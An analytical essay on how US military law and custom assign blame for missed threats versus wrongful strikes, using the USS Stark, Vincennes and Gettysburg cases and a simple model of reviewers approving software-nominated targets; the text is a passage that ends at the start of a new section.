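# Blame for missed threats and blame for wrongful strikes in military organizations

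## The two errors, the two kinds of blame and the approval threshold

Armed forces can make two opposite mistakes about who is a threat. They can fail to recognise an attacker, who then kills members of the force or people they were guarding. They can also mistake civilians for attackers and kill them. After either mistake, commanders, investigators and sometimes courts have to decide who was at fault and what the consequences should be, which may range from a quiet talk to a prison sentence.

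Some militaries now use software that proposes targets faster than people could find them, and a person approves or rejects each proposal. If reviewers expect serious trouble for rejecting a target that later attacks, and very little for approving one that turns out to be a family, they may lean towards approving. This prediction assumes that blame is in fact unequal, that reviewers expect it to reach them, that it affects their decisions, and that it pushes them towards approval. Any of these assumptions could be wrong, and the last is more likely to be wrong than one might think.

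A *missed threat* is a real attacker or attack that the responsible people failed to recognise or stop. The crew of the American frigate USS Stark missed one in 1987, when an Iraqi aircraft fired on the ship. A *wrongful strike* is one that kills civilians because someone misjudged the target. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for a fighter. A wrongful strike, in this sense, may or may not be illegal. The term excludes attacks on real military targets in which the planners foresaw and accepted civilian deaths, because nobody misjudged the target.

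### Machine-nominated targets and their reviewers

A *machine-nominated target* is a person, place or object that software has proposed or ranked as a target for people to approve or reject. The *reviewer* is the analyst, officer or lawyer who makes that decision. In the US military, this work is part of a six-phase cycle, which Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes in its analysis of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, they match weapons to the targets, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. Most reviewing happens while staff develop the target. Under doctrine, staff should use every kind of intelligence to confirm that the object is currently a lawful military objective, rather than accept a database's label.

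Targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander share that duty, but as Just Security points out, a lawyer who receives a file with an out-of-date label will find nothing wrong with the file. Rona (2026) adds in *The Iranian School Strike* that the people who control a targeting system, and those who form the last defence against its misuse, are hard to hold accountable, so they have less incentive to avoid mistakes than someone who clearly answers for the result.

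Neither analysis develops a further asymmetry: an approval usually needs several people to agree, while one firm refusal may be enough to stop a strike. Blame for a wrongful strike can therefore be spread among everyone who approved it, while blame for rejecting a target that later attacks can fall on one person. This favours the hypothesis, provided that someone connects the attack with the rejection. Often nobody will, because a rejection leaves at most a log entry, whereas a wrongful strike leaves bodies at a known place and time.

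### From counselling to court-martial

Blame in the US military has several levels of severity. The mildest is counselling, in which a superior tells the person what they did wrong. Next is a letter of reprimand, which is a written rebuke. A letter kept in a local file may do little lasting harm, but promotion boards will see one on the permanent record, and it can end an officer's career. Above that is non-judicial punishment, in which a commander decides on guilt and penalty without a trial. The penalty may be lost pay, confinement to base or, for enlisted personnel, a lower rank.

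Relief from command removes an officer from a post. The superior who orders it does not have to prove an offence and commonly cites a loss of confidence. Blocked promotion can be slower and less visible, but officers whom boards repeatedly pass over may have to leave the military. Forced retirement ends the career, sometimes at a reduced rank and pension. Only a court-martial, a criminal trial under military law, can produce a conviction, a prison sentence and a punitive discharge.

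This order is rough, since a permanent reprimand may ruin a captain's career but hardly trouble a colonel about to retire. More importantly, most of these steps require no court finding, so a commander can relieve or reprimand someone whom no prosecutor could convict. The sanctions a reviewer has reason to fear therefore depend at least as much on the habits of superiors as on the criminal code.

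Two kinds of inquiry come between an event and any discipline. An administrative investigation, often called a 15-6 after the Army regulation that governs it, is a non-criminal inquiry in which an appointed officer finds facts and recommends action. A civilian casualty assessment determines only whether a strike more likely than not harmed civilians. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines more than 1,300 of these assessments from the air campaign in Iraq and Syria. Most inquiries into possible civilian deaths stop at this stage, and discipline is rare in the files.

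### What the law asks after each error

Either error can be charged as dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code for US service members. According to the Joint Service Committee on Military Justice's *Punitive Articles*, the part of the court-martial manual that explains each offence, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed in it wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency. Neglect means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Honest ineptitude is a defence, and the manual gives the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still fails to qualify.

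Negligent dereliction carries at most three months' confinement. If it causes death or grievous bodily harm to someone else, the maximum rises to eighteen months and a bad-conduct discharge. The prosecution does not have to prove intent to cause the harm.

Simple negligence is a low bar for a criminal conviction, and officers have challenged it. *United States v. Lawson* (Sullivan, 1993) concerned the appeal of a Marine officer convicted of dereliction in a case connected with the death of a lance corporal. The officer told the U.S. Court of Military Appeals that simple negligence might be enough for uncomplicated duties but not for more sophisticated tactical decisions. A reviewer weighing an ambiguous target could make the same argument. The argument has not displaced the negligence standard. In 2018, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces held in *United States v. Blanks* that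 military law had recognised negligent dereliction since the Uniform Code of Military Justice began.

There is also a special offence for missed threats, called misbehaviour before the enemy. Article 99, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, lists nine forms of it, with death as the maximum penalty. One is wilfully failing to do one's utmost to engage or destroy an enemy one has a duty to engage. Another is endangering a unit or place through disobedience, neglect or intentional misconduct. A reviewer who rejects a target out of honest doubt has not wilfully failed to engage, but a careless rejection that exposes a unit to attack might count as endangering it through neglect.

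The Joint Service Committee on Military Justice explains that being "before the enemy" depends on tactical relation, not on distance. An anti-aircraft crew awaiting an air raid can qualify while miles from enemy lines, but an organisation away from the fighting does not qualify if it has no part in a current or imminent operation. The article therefore seems more likely to apply to an analyst clearing targets for tonight's raid than to one who maintains a database in peacetime, although the manual does not discuss either.

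The code has no equivalent article for striking too readily. The closest is a clause of Article 99 against causing false alarms without reasonable excuse, which shows that the drafters had considered the opposite error. Some of the code's penalties seem out of proportion to one another. A lookout who wrongfully sits down on post in wartime faces up to two years' confinement, six months more than the maximum for a person whose negligent dereliction of duty kills someone.

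Article 92 also applies to a careless strike on civilians. Just Security considers it the most realistic way to hold individuals accountable, because prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused meant to hit civilians. On paper, then, neglect is enough for liability whether someone misses a threat or strikes the wrong target. The difference is that failing to fight is also a separate offence, and that someone who attacked in error has defences available.

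The main defence is mistake of fact. Under the rulings collected in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Core Criminal Law Subjects*, an honest mistake defeats a charge that requires specific intent, wilfulness or knowledge of a particular fact, even if the mistake was unreasonable. If the offence requires only general intent, the mistake must also be reasonable. The homicide offences are poorly suited to targeting decisions. Kumar (2026) observes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the code defines no specific war crimes, so prosecutors would have to adapt the article they use for a domestic murder.

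The law of war, the international rules on how armies may fight, works similarly. Armies may attack only military objectives and must do everything feasible to verify their targets. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires decisions to be made in good faith, based on the information available at the time. Kumar notes that under this standard, "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions. Since 2023 the manual has also required attackers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information indicates otherwise. An honest and reasonable mistake therefore usually excuses a strike on civilians.

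Two NATO attacks on Yugoslavia in 1999, which Hathaway and Khan take from the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, show how much it matters whether a mistake was reasonable. In the first, a pilot aiming at a railway bridge did not know that a train was about to cross it, and his bomb hit the train. He then released a second bomb, which also hit the train. The committee that reviewed the case for the war crimes prosecutor disagreed about whether the second release was reckless but agreed that it did not warrant investigation. In the other attack, American airmen bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because an outdated map led them to believe it was a Yugoslav military supply office. Milanovic judges that error honest but probably unreasonable, since many feasible checks would have exposed it.

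Some philosophers would excuse far fewer mistakes. *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes* argues that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes result from mistakes that meet the moral test for an excuse, because the organisation distorts what its members know. This argument concerns moral fault, and a court-martial would still ask what the individual could reasonably have known.

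### The dispute over recklessness

Recklessness falls between negligence and intent. A reckless attacker notices a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent one fails to notice such a risk but should have. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make a wrongful strike a war crime. The answer matters most for an officer who suspected that the file was wrong and signed it anyway.

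Hathaway and Khan argue that recklessness can be enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose readings of the law of war carry great weight, has held for decades that "wilful" attacks include reckless ones. In 2003 trial judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted that reading in the *Galić* case, and later judgments there repeated it.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, supports the opposite view. It requires intent and knowledge, so an honest belief that the victims were combatants defeats the charge, even if that belief was unreasonable. Hathaway and Khan reply that the treaty governs only a court of last resort for the gravest crimes and expressly leaves other international law unchanged.

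*Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (Cox 2021) disputes the legal basis for the rule. Cox, a former army lawyer, notes that the Red Cross study of customary law rests its rule on a single judgment, about a prison camp. *Galić*, which does concern attacks on civilians, relied in turn on a Red Cross commentary. Cox accepts that tribunals have allowed recklessness in specific, limited conditions but regards the *Galić* line of cases as irreparably flawed. Because the authorities rely on each other, it is hard to call the rule settled, but this does not show that the rule is wrong. A Sierra Leone tribunal also supports Hathaway and Khan, though its ruling concerned people who assist crimes, not people who choose targets.

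The legal scholar Jens Ohlin also objects on principle. An attacker who bombs a real military target knowing that bystanders will die is more certain of their deaths than any reckless attacker. If recklessness counts as intent to attack civilians, Ohlin argues, then all lawful collateral damage becomes a crime. He would prefer that states create a new offence of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan answer that collateral damage is a separate question. That seems right as far as it goes, because the person who accepts bystander deaths has still identified a military target correctly.

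Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute. According to Rona, who worked on a companion document, the drafters left it out because they found the standard too vague for criminal punishment. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target may still help to prove intent or recklessness.

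The scope of American law is disputed. Rona contends that the US War Crimes Act covers some failures of precaution, through provisions of a 1907 treaty that it incorporates. Just Security describes the act as aimed at intentional harm, with an exception for collateral damage and lawful attacks. In practice, US military lawyers read "willfully" as "deliberately", and Hathaway and Khan know of no case in which a court has held an American service member criminally responsible for a mistaken strike in the counterterrorism campaigns. A reviewer in an American headquarters is unlikely to face a war crimes charge and more likely to face a reprimand.

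### The approval threshold

Law and custom together determine the consequences of each error for the person who makes it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg write that officials in civilian settings overweight the mistakes that others notice and blame on them. For example, releasing a defendant who reoffends makes news, but almost no one notices the detention of a defendant who would have done no harm. Their argument is theoretical and does not concern soldiers, but a simple calculation extends it to them.

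Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement, that a target is genuine. Let *W* be the personal cost that the reviewer expects from approving a target that is in fact wrong, and *M* the personal cost expected from rejecting one that is in fact genuine. Each is the chance of punishment multiplied by its weight. Approving then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, because it hurts the reviewer only if the target is wrong. Rejecting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. A purely self-interested reviewer approves when approving is cheaper:

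(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *M*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the *approval threshold*, or how likely a target must seem to be genuine before the reviewer approves it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly rejecting a target is worse than wrongly approving one, the threshold falls below 0.5, and the reviewer approves doubtful targets.

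In an invented example, any punishment, for either error, is a loss of 100 units for the reviewer. Reviewers are punished for 1% of wrongful strikes, so *W* is 1. They are punished for 30% of the attacks that investigators trace back to a rejection, but *M* also depends on how often a wrongly rejected target leads to such an attack, so the 30% rate alone does not show a heavy bias against rejecting.

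| Wrongly rejected genuine targets that lead to a traced attack | *M* | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 6 | 0.14 |

When 5% of missed threats are traced, the reviewer approves some targets that are more likely wrong than right. If better logging of decisions raises that share to 20%, a one-in-seven chance of being right is enough for approval. At 0.5%, the same reviewer, under the same rules and penalties, approves only when at least 87% sure. The pressures to approve and to reject balance when tracing is about 3.3%. Tripling the penalty for a missed threat in the 0.5% case lowers the threshold only to 69%, so the reviewer remains cautious. A list of who received what punishment cannot, on its own, establish whether reviewers feel pushed to approve or to reject.

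The Asser Institute recommends better records of decisions in AI targeting systems so that investigators can trace errors. Those records may expose rejections as well as bad approvals. If they quadruple both kinds of blame in the example, *W* becomes 4, *M* becomes 6, and the threshold stays at 0.40. If they expose mainly rejections, the threshold falls and reviewers become less careful.

A low threshold can be justified, because some errors are worse than others. Cofone and Strandburg cite the old maxim that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers. With that ratio of harms, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.91. A reviewer guarding a crowded barracks might defensibly accept a far lower one. The problem arises when the reviewer's personal stakes lead to a different threshold from the one that the harms to everyone else would justify.

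The formula also omits conscience, which for many people will outweigh a reprimand, and the option of asking for another look, which real reviewers often have. It takes *p* as given, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, raises *p*. A reviewer with a strict threshold who trusts the software too much will approve the same bad targets as one who fears blame for a missed threat. Experiments on people who overrule a machine can begin to separate excessive trust from fear.

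Pressure for speed is another rival explanation. Suppose the reviewer incurs a penalty, *R*, for every rejection, whether or not the target is genuine, because a commander wants more approvals. The threshold becomes (*W* − *R*) / (*W* + *M*). With *W* at 1 and *M* at 1.5, an *R* of 0.5 halves the threshold to 0.20. An *R* of 1 lowers it to zero, so the reviewer approves everything, regardless of the blame for missed threats.

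### Three settings

How large *M* is depends heavily on the situation, and three situations recur in the cases.

The link between a missed threat and the decision to hold fire is tightest in self-defence, when people have only minutes to decide. A ship's crew sees an aircraft closing, or guards see a car that does not slow down. Rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom forces may fire, let them shoot first at signs of an imminent attack, known as hostile intent. If they wrongly hold fire, the attack hits them, and no log is needed to trace it to their decision. If the chance of tracing a miss is set to 100% in the invented example, *M* is 30 and the threshold is about 0.03. But a crew that fires on thin evidence may be afraid of missiles rather than boards of inquiry, so this setting is a poor place to look for the effect of blame alone.

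The situation is different when a drone crew watches a fleeting target for hours, such as a car that may belong to a bomber and may drive out of reach. The crew members are usually not in danger, though others may be. They have time to look for children, query the original tip and ask for a second opinion. They also leave recordings and a record of who made each decision, so if the car escapes and a bomb goes off, investigators can find out who let it go. Blame could well matter here. The law gives the crew only partial protection. According to Just Security, what counts as a feasible check depends on the time available, but Hathaway and Khan find nothing in the law that grants extra latitude for time-sensitive targets as such.

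Staff may also compile target lists over months or years, mostly of buildings and other fixed sites. A rejected warehouse will probably still be there next week, and if an attack follows, it may be impossible to connect it with one refusal among thousands. *M* should therefore be small, and a reviewer who thinks only of punishment should be rather cautious about approving targets. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because software can nominate more targets for these lists than in any other setting.

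However, reviewers may have little time to check a list prepared in advance. Rona writes that AI identified thousands of targets for the opening of the 2026 war with Iran, and that analysts in other conflicts had 20 seconds to judge each target. At that pace, *R* may matter more than *M*, and one cannot tell from a high approval rate alone which of them caused it.

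## USS Stark and USS Vincennes, 1987–1988

Late in the Iran–Iraq War, both countries attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf, and the US Navy patrolled there to protect neutral shipping. In 1987, the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. General George Crist, the regional commander, ordered both inquiries, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed both. Few pairs of cases have so much in common, but the crews differed in more than their opposite mistakes.

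### Holding fire on the Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp reconstructed the evening of 17 May 1987 minute by minute in a report that the US Navy (2018) released with his opinions blacked out. The Stark's officers had known about the Iraqi Mirage fighter for about an hour before it fired. At around 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, stopped in the combat information center, where the crew tracks contacts and controls the ship's weapons, and told the officer on watch, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the fighter closely. Brindel then went to the bridge and later to his cabin.

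At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. Moncrief saw the turn at 21:07, about when the pilot fired the first of two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The ship sent its first radio challenge at 21:08. Both missiles hit at around 21:09, less than half a minute apart.

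The Stark's crew was not ready to defend the ship and never fired a weapon. Nobody was working the weapons control console, and the ensign who went to take it over had to ask the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, to get out of the chair. The technician who ran the Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, had gone to the toilet, and the gun stayed on stand-by. According to a US Naval Institute article on the attack, another operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily.

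The same article attributes the calm to Iraq's standing as almost an ally, whose pilots had flown some 330 such missions in nine months and passed over American ships every day. Commanders in the Gulf worried about mines and about political embarrassments, such as shooting down a friendly Iraqi jet. If that is right, the prospect of being blamed for shooting did influence the Stark's officers. They worked under Navy expectations that had set a high threshold for firing, and then missed a threat.

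But restraint cannot be the whole explanation. Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had met an approaching Mirage under the same rules. They radioed it at 39 miles, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys, and the pilot never turned towards them. None of these steps required them to fire. The Stark's officers failed to question the pilot and prepare their defenses, so they never got as far as deciding whether to fire. They are therefore an imperfect comparison for a reviewer who examines a proposed target and rejects it.

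### What happened to the Stark's officers

A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, and both faced charges of dereliction of duty over the ship's readiness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, chose non-judicial punishment instead. The two men gave up their right to a trial, acknowledged in writing that they were accountable for the ship's inadequate protection, and received letters of reprimand. Kelso said he went no further because the attack had come from an unlikely source, both men had been heroic in saving the ship, and a long trial would have deepened the families' grief.

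Moncrief's and Brindel's careers ended anyway. Moncrief resigned after about eight years' service, without a pension. Brindel asked to retire and left as a commander, one rank down, which cost him about $100,000 in retirement pay over his expected lifetime. He retired at the lower rank because he had not served the three years needed to retire as a captain, not because Kelso had demoted him. The executive officer received a letter of admonition, a milder rebuke.

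Other captains may well have missed the technicality about rank. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn't Go 'High Enough'* described Brindel as "forced to retire at a lower rank because of the attack". In that article Brindel also complained that investigators had not scrutinised his superiors. An officer reading it could reasonably have concluded that blame for a missed threat goes no higher than the ship's captain. The hypothesis depends more on what officers believe about punishment than on its legal form.

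### The rules of engagement after the Stark

Crowe described the Navy's response to the Stark attack in his endorsement, the senior officer's review at the front of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that commanders received revised rules of engagement, which clarified their authority to act once someone showed hostile intent. Their superiors emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at and that they had "an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". Every arriving crew, including that of the Vincennes, was briefed on the rules and on past incidents. Crowe added that every commander in the Gulf had these thoughts constantly in mind.

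Under the rules in force on the night of the attack, which Sharp had quoted, a commander already had "not only the right, but also the responsibility" to take all possible measures to protect his unit. The rules continued: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The Navy modified the rules afterwards, but the published files omit the new wording. As far as one can judge from the public text, the emphasis changed at least as much as the content.

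In April 1988, after an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate, the US Navy fought a one-day battle with Iranian forces. President Reagan then loosened the rules of engagement again, allowing American ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchantmen, according to *The Fog of War* by Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command. By that summer, several things besides the attack on the Stark were pushing crews to fire sooner.

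### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many contacts at once. On the morning of 3 July 1988, its crew was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. The US Department of Defense file shows that the crew's memories and the tapes differed more as the minutes passed.

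| Time (GMT) | What the ship's computers recorded | What people in the combat information center did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact at 47 nautical miles, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | A supervisor announces a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 and plans to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
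| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Reports of falling altitude begin; the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Two missiles leave the ship |

The first label, which Crowe phrased as "unidentified assumed hostile", meant that an aircraft leaving that airfield counted as a threat until someone showed otherwise.

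The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 because of a quirk in the identification equipment. Aircraft answer an electronic query with a code, and some codes are military. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved with the aircraft, but the device kept querying the airspace over the airport because an operator had to move the query area by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had probably picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas and attributed its code to the airliner. The code never appeared again, but by then another operator had tagged the contact as an F-14 on the large shared screen.

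The altitude error is harder to explain. A petty officer responsible for keeping the tactical picture current had become sure that the contact was an F-14. He broke into the internal circuit at every opening to report that it was diving, and was yelling towards the end, although his console showed it climbing. Navy doctors called this "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress disregard information that does not fit what they already believe. Fogarty also thought that the petty officer might have read out ranges that others heard as altitudes.

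Cox also describes a confusion over tracking numbers, in which the Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it. The computers reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so when the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about that jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's account differs. He found that no second aircraft shared the airliner's new number, which leaves open whether someone asked about the old one.

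Some memories of the aircraft diving may have formed only after the missile hit. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but according to the tapes, the aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after impact, as it fell.

Aegis correctly recorded the civilian code and the steady climb throughout. It could not identify aircraft types, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised that it could. Its large screens did not show altitude, which an officer had to look up on a small readout at a console. The captain, Will Rogers, relied on his air-warfare adviser for the altitude, and the adviser relied on the petty officer. The adviser later testified that data meant nothing to him, because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Fogarty believed that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired.

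The error aboard the Vincennes was close to the opposite of automation bias. The crew judged the airliner to be a threat, even though the ship's software held evidence that would have saved it. We can therefore learn little from the crew's conduct about how reviewers treat targets nominated by a machine.

### Crowe clears the captain

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone. Crist agreed about Rogers but issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser, who could have checked the altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named the adviser as Lieutenant Commander Lustig.

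Crowe recommended cancelling even this non-punitive letter, for two reasons. He found that Lustig's performance did not amount to culpability. He also argued that such a letter is meant to teach an officer privately, without going on his record or affecting his career, and that so much publicity had made this impossible. The Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn. Crowe's point about publicity is odd but not absurd. Newspapers had covered the Stark's officers too, but their reprimands were punishments, and publicity does not defeat the purpose of a punishment. Crowe could have recommended something more formal if he had thought Lustig at fault, so the finding of no culpability must have been his main reason.

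In his defence of Rogers, Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect that the aircraft was part of the battle with the boats until someone proved otherwise, and "The proof never came." He argued that even the false F-14 report had made little difference, because without it the contact would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain "would be obligated to treat it in the same manner". He concluded that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". In terms of the approval threshold, Crowe was describing an order to fire when the probability of a real attack was fairly low.

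Crist read the same evidence differently and thought that the last report, of an aircraft diving at the ship, "may have been pivotal". How well the case supports the hypothesis about blame depends a good deal on whether Crowe or Crist was right. If Crowe was right, the rules and the default label would have led Rogers to fire on weak evidence, which shows a push towards firing. If Crist was right, Rogers fired because he believed that an F-14 was diving at him. An officer with no fear of blame would probably have done the same, so the case is no evidence of where Rogers's threshold for firing lay.

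Carlucci told reporters that the question was not whether the crew had made mistakes but whether the mistakes were critical and due to negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy left Rogers in command and gave him the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. According to a US Naval Institute article published five years after the shootdown, other key officers also received medals, and everyone aboard the Vincennes and the frigate beside it received combat action ribbons. An end-of-tour medal covers a whole period of command, so Rogers's was not necessarily a reward for what he did on 3 July, but the Navy plainly did not see that day as a reason to withhold it.

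The contrast with the Stark is strong enough to support the first part of the hypothesis, that blame is unequal. The Navy judged Brindel and Moncrief by what they should have prepared for. Crowe excused Rogers given "what was in his mind at the time", although some of what Rogers believed was wrong and the ship's own computers could have corrected it.

Factors other than the type of error could also explain the difference. The Stark's captain was in his cabin and weapons stations were empty, while the Vincennes had its full crew at battle stations. The Stark's victims were American sailors, and those of the Vincennes were mostly citizens of a hostile state. Politics may have mattered as well. According to the US Naval Institute article, Vice President George Bush had told the United Nations, four months before a presidential election, that the Vincennes acted in self-defence. Punishing Rogers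 would have undercut him.

### Did the Stark cause the Vincennes to fire?

Part of the link between the Stark and the Vincennes is documented. The Navy changed its rules because of the Stark, and superiors reminded commanders of their duty to protect their ships. In his opinions, Fogarty lists "the thought of the Stark incident" among the human elements at work in the minutes before the Vincennes fired, and he includes the incident among the main grounds for the decision to fire.

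Rogers's account gives the hypothesis less support. Fogarty's findings of fact list sixteen indicators that Rogers remembered relying on, one of which is blacked out. The fifteen legible ones include recent F-14 movements, the unanswered warnings and the reported altitude, but none mentions the Stark. In the public record, the connection therefore rests more on Fogarty's judgement about Rogers than on anything Rogers is known to have told him.

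Those aboard the Vincennes could have had the Stark in mind without thinking about Brindel's career. Thirty-seven sailors had died on the Stark, and a captain who remembered that had reason enough to fire early. No one in the published file mentions fear of punishment, so that motive is an inference. It is plausible, since newspapers had reported Brindel's retirement the summer before, but the documents would look the same if no one aboard had thought about it.

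Commander David Carlson, on the frigate USS Sides 18 miles from the Vincennes, was following the same contact under the same rules, with a data link that gave him much the same picture. He judged it no threat because it was climbing, it was slow, it gave off no radar signals, and no F-14 had ever attacked a ship in this way. His judgment suggests that the new rules and the memory of the Stark were not enough to make a captain shoot. However, he was under less pressure, because the aircraft was not heading straight for him and nobody was firing at his ship.

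Carlson kept his view to himself. He told the US Naval Institute that he had begun to doubt his own reading because he thought Rogers, with an Aegis cruiser, must know something he did not. His trust in the machine seems to have contributed to the deaths, although he had no authority over the shot. Fogarty also listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons why Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who did have that authority, agreed to the engagement.

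Several other explanations need no fear of blame. The gun battle took most of Rogers's attention, and he had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. A gun jammed, and the hard turn that followed sent books and equipment flying across the combat information center. In the month before, American ships had issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the Gulf, and only two had gone to airliners, which would have made an airliner seem unlikely. (It was a misleading guide. Crews challenge only the aircraft that already worry them, and ten civilian flights were due out of Bandar Abbas that day.)

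Officers on the Sides called Rogers's ship, the Vincennes, "Robocruiser". The nickname dates from a month before the shootdown, when headquarters ordered him to back away from an Iranian frigate. Cox writes that on 3 July Rogers left his assigned station and, after Iranian boats fired near his helicopter, chased them at full speed into Iranian waters, against standing orders. The helicopter's pilot admitted to investigators that he had flown closer to the boats than the rules allowed. According to ship's data that Crowe disclosed to Congress in 1992, the boats turned towards the Vincennes at 09:42 local time, a minute after Rogers got permission to fire on them.

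The US Naval Institute article argues at length that Rogers created the time pressure that later excused him. Fogarty and Crowe closely examined the last minutes but not the half-hour of high-speed pursuit that led to them. Rogers denied having entered Iranian waters and said he headed north to protect his helicopter. If his critics are right, his boldness explains much of the shootdown and was already present before the airliner took off. A captain that bold may also worry less than most about boards of inquiry.

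Two details make it less likely that Captain Rogers was frightened into firing. When his air-warfare adviser wanted to shoot at 20 miles, Rogers waited because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. He also told Less that he meant to fire, and Less agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first.

Less's agreement may have protected Rogers later. Carlson, a harsh critic, thought that investigators avoided the question of blame because punishing Rogers would have meant punishing Less for giving permission. This is only Carlson's theory, but it is consistent with the idea that blame for a wrongful strike spreads to everyone who approved it. On the Stark, by contrast, nobody higher up had approved Moncrief's "No, wait."

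### The USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Navy had to judge a similar mistake 36 years later, this time against its own aviators. On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, was defending the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Its crew mistook an American F/A-18 that was coming in to land for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed within one or two plane lengths of another jet. The crew made the same kind of error as the Vincennes's crew, though this was not a wrongful strike in the sense used here because no civilians died.

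The crew of the Gettysburg also had better excuses in some respects than the crew of the Vincennes, whose equipment had worked. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the system that should have identified the jets had broken down repeatedly, and the people on watch did not know it was out. The data link that shared aircraft positions kept failing. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it ran. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also attributes the error partly to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

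Yet the Gettysburg's investigators judged its captain more harshly than Fogarty had judged Rogers. They measured the captain's decision "against the totality of information available" to him and found it "neither responsible nor prudent". Fogarty had called Rogers prudent based on what Rogers believed. If Fogarty had applied the later test, the airliner's civilian transponder code and climbing altitude, both available on the Vincennes's own consoles, would have counted heavily against Rogers.

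The Navy may have become stricter since 1988, or it may judge a mistaken shot more severely when it endangers the Navy's own aviators. One case is not enough to tell which. Either way, the Gettysburg case is evidence against the claim that American officers can always expect leniency when they fire too readily.

The Navy has kept most of the consequences for the officers secret, redacting their names and any punishments. The captain, Justin Hodges, handed over command a little more than a month after the shootdown. The War Zone writes that he was "relieved", a word the Navy uses for both routine handovers and dismissals. A senior officer told reporters that there had been "accountability actions" for all the operators involved, but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." Officers on other ships can therefore learn the consequences of shooting too soon only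 through rumour. By contrast, newspapers reported Brindel's lower rank and reduced pension within a day.

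## Attacks on American bases and ships: who was punished

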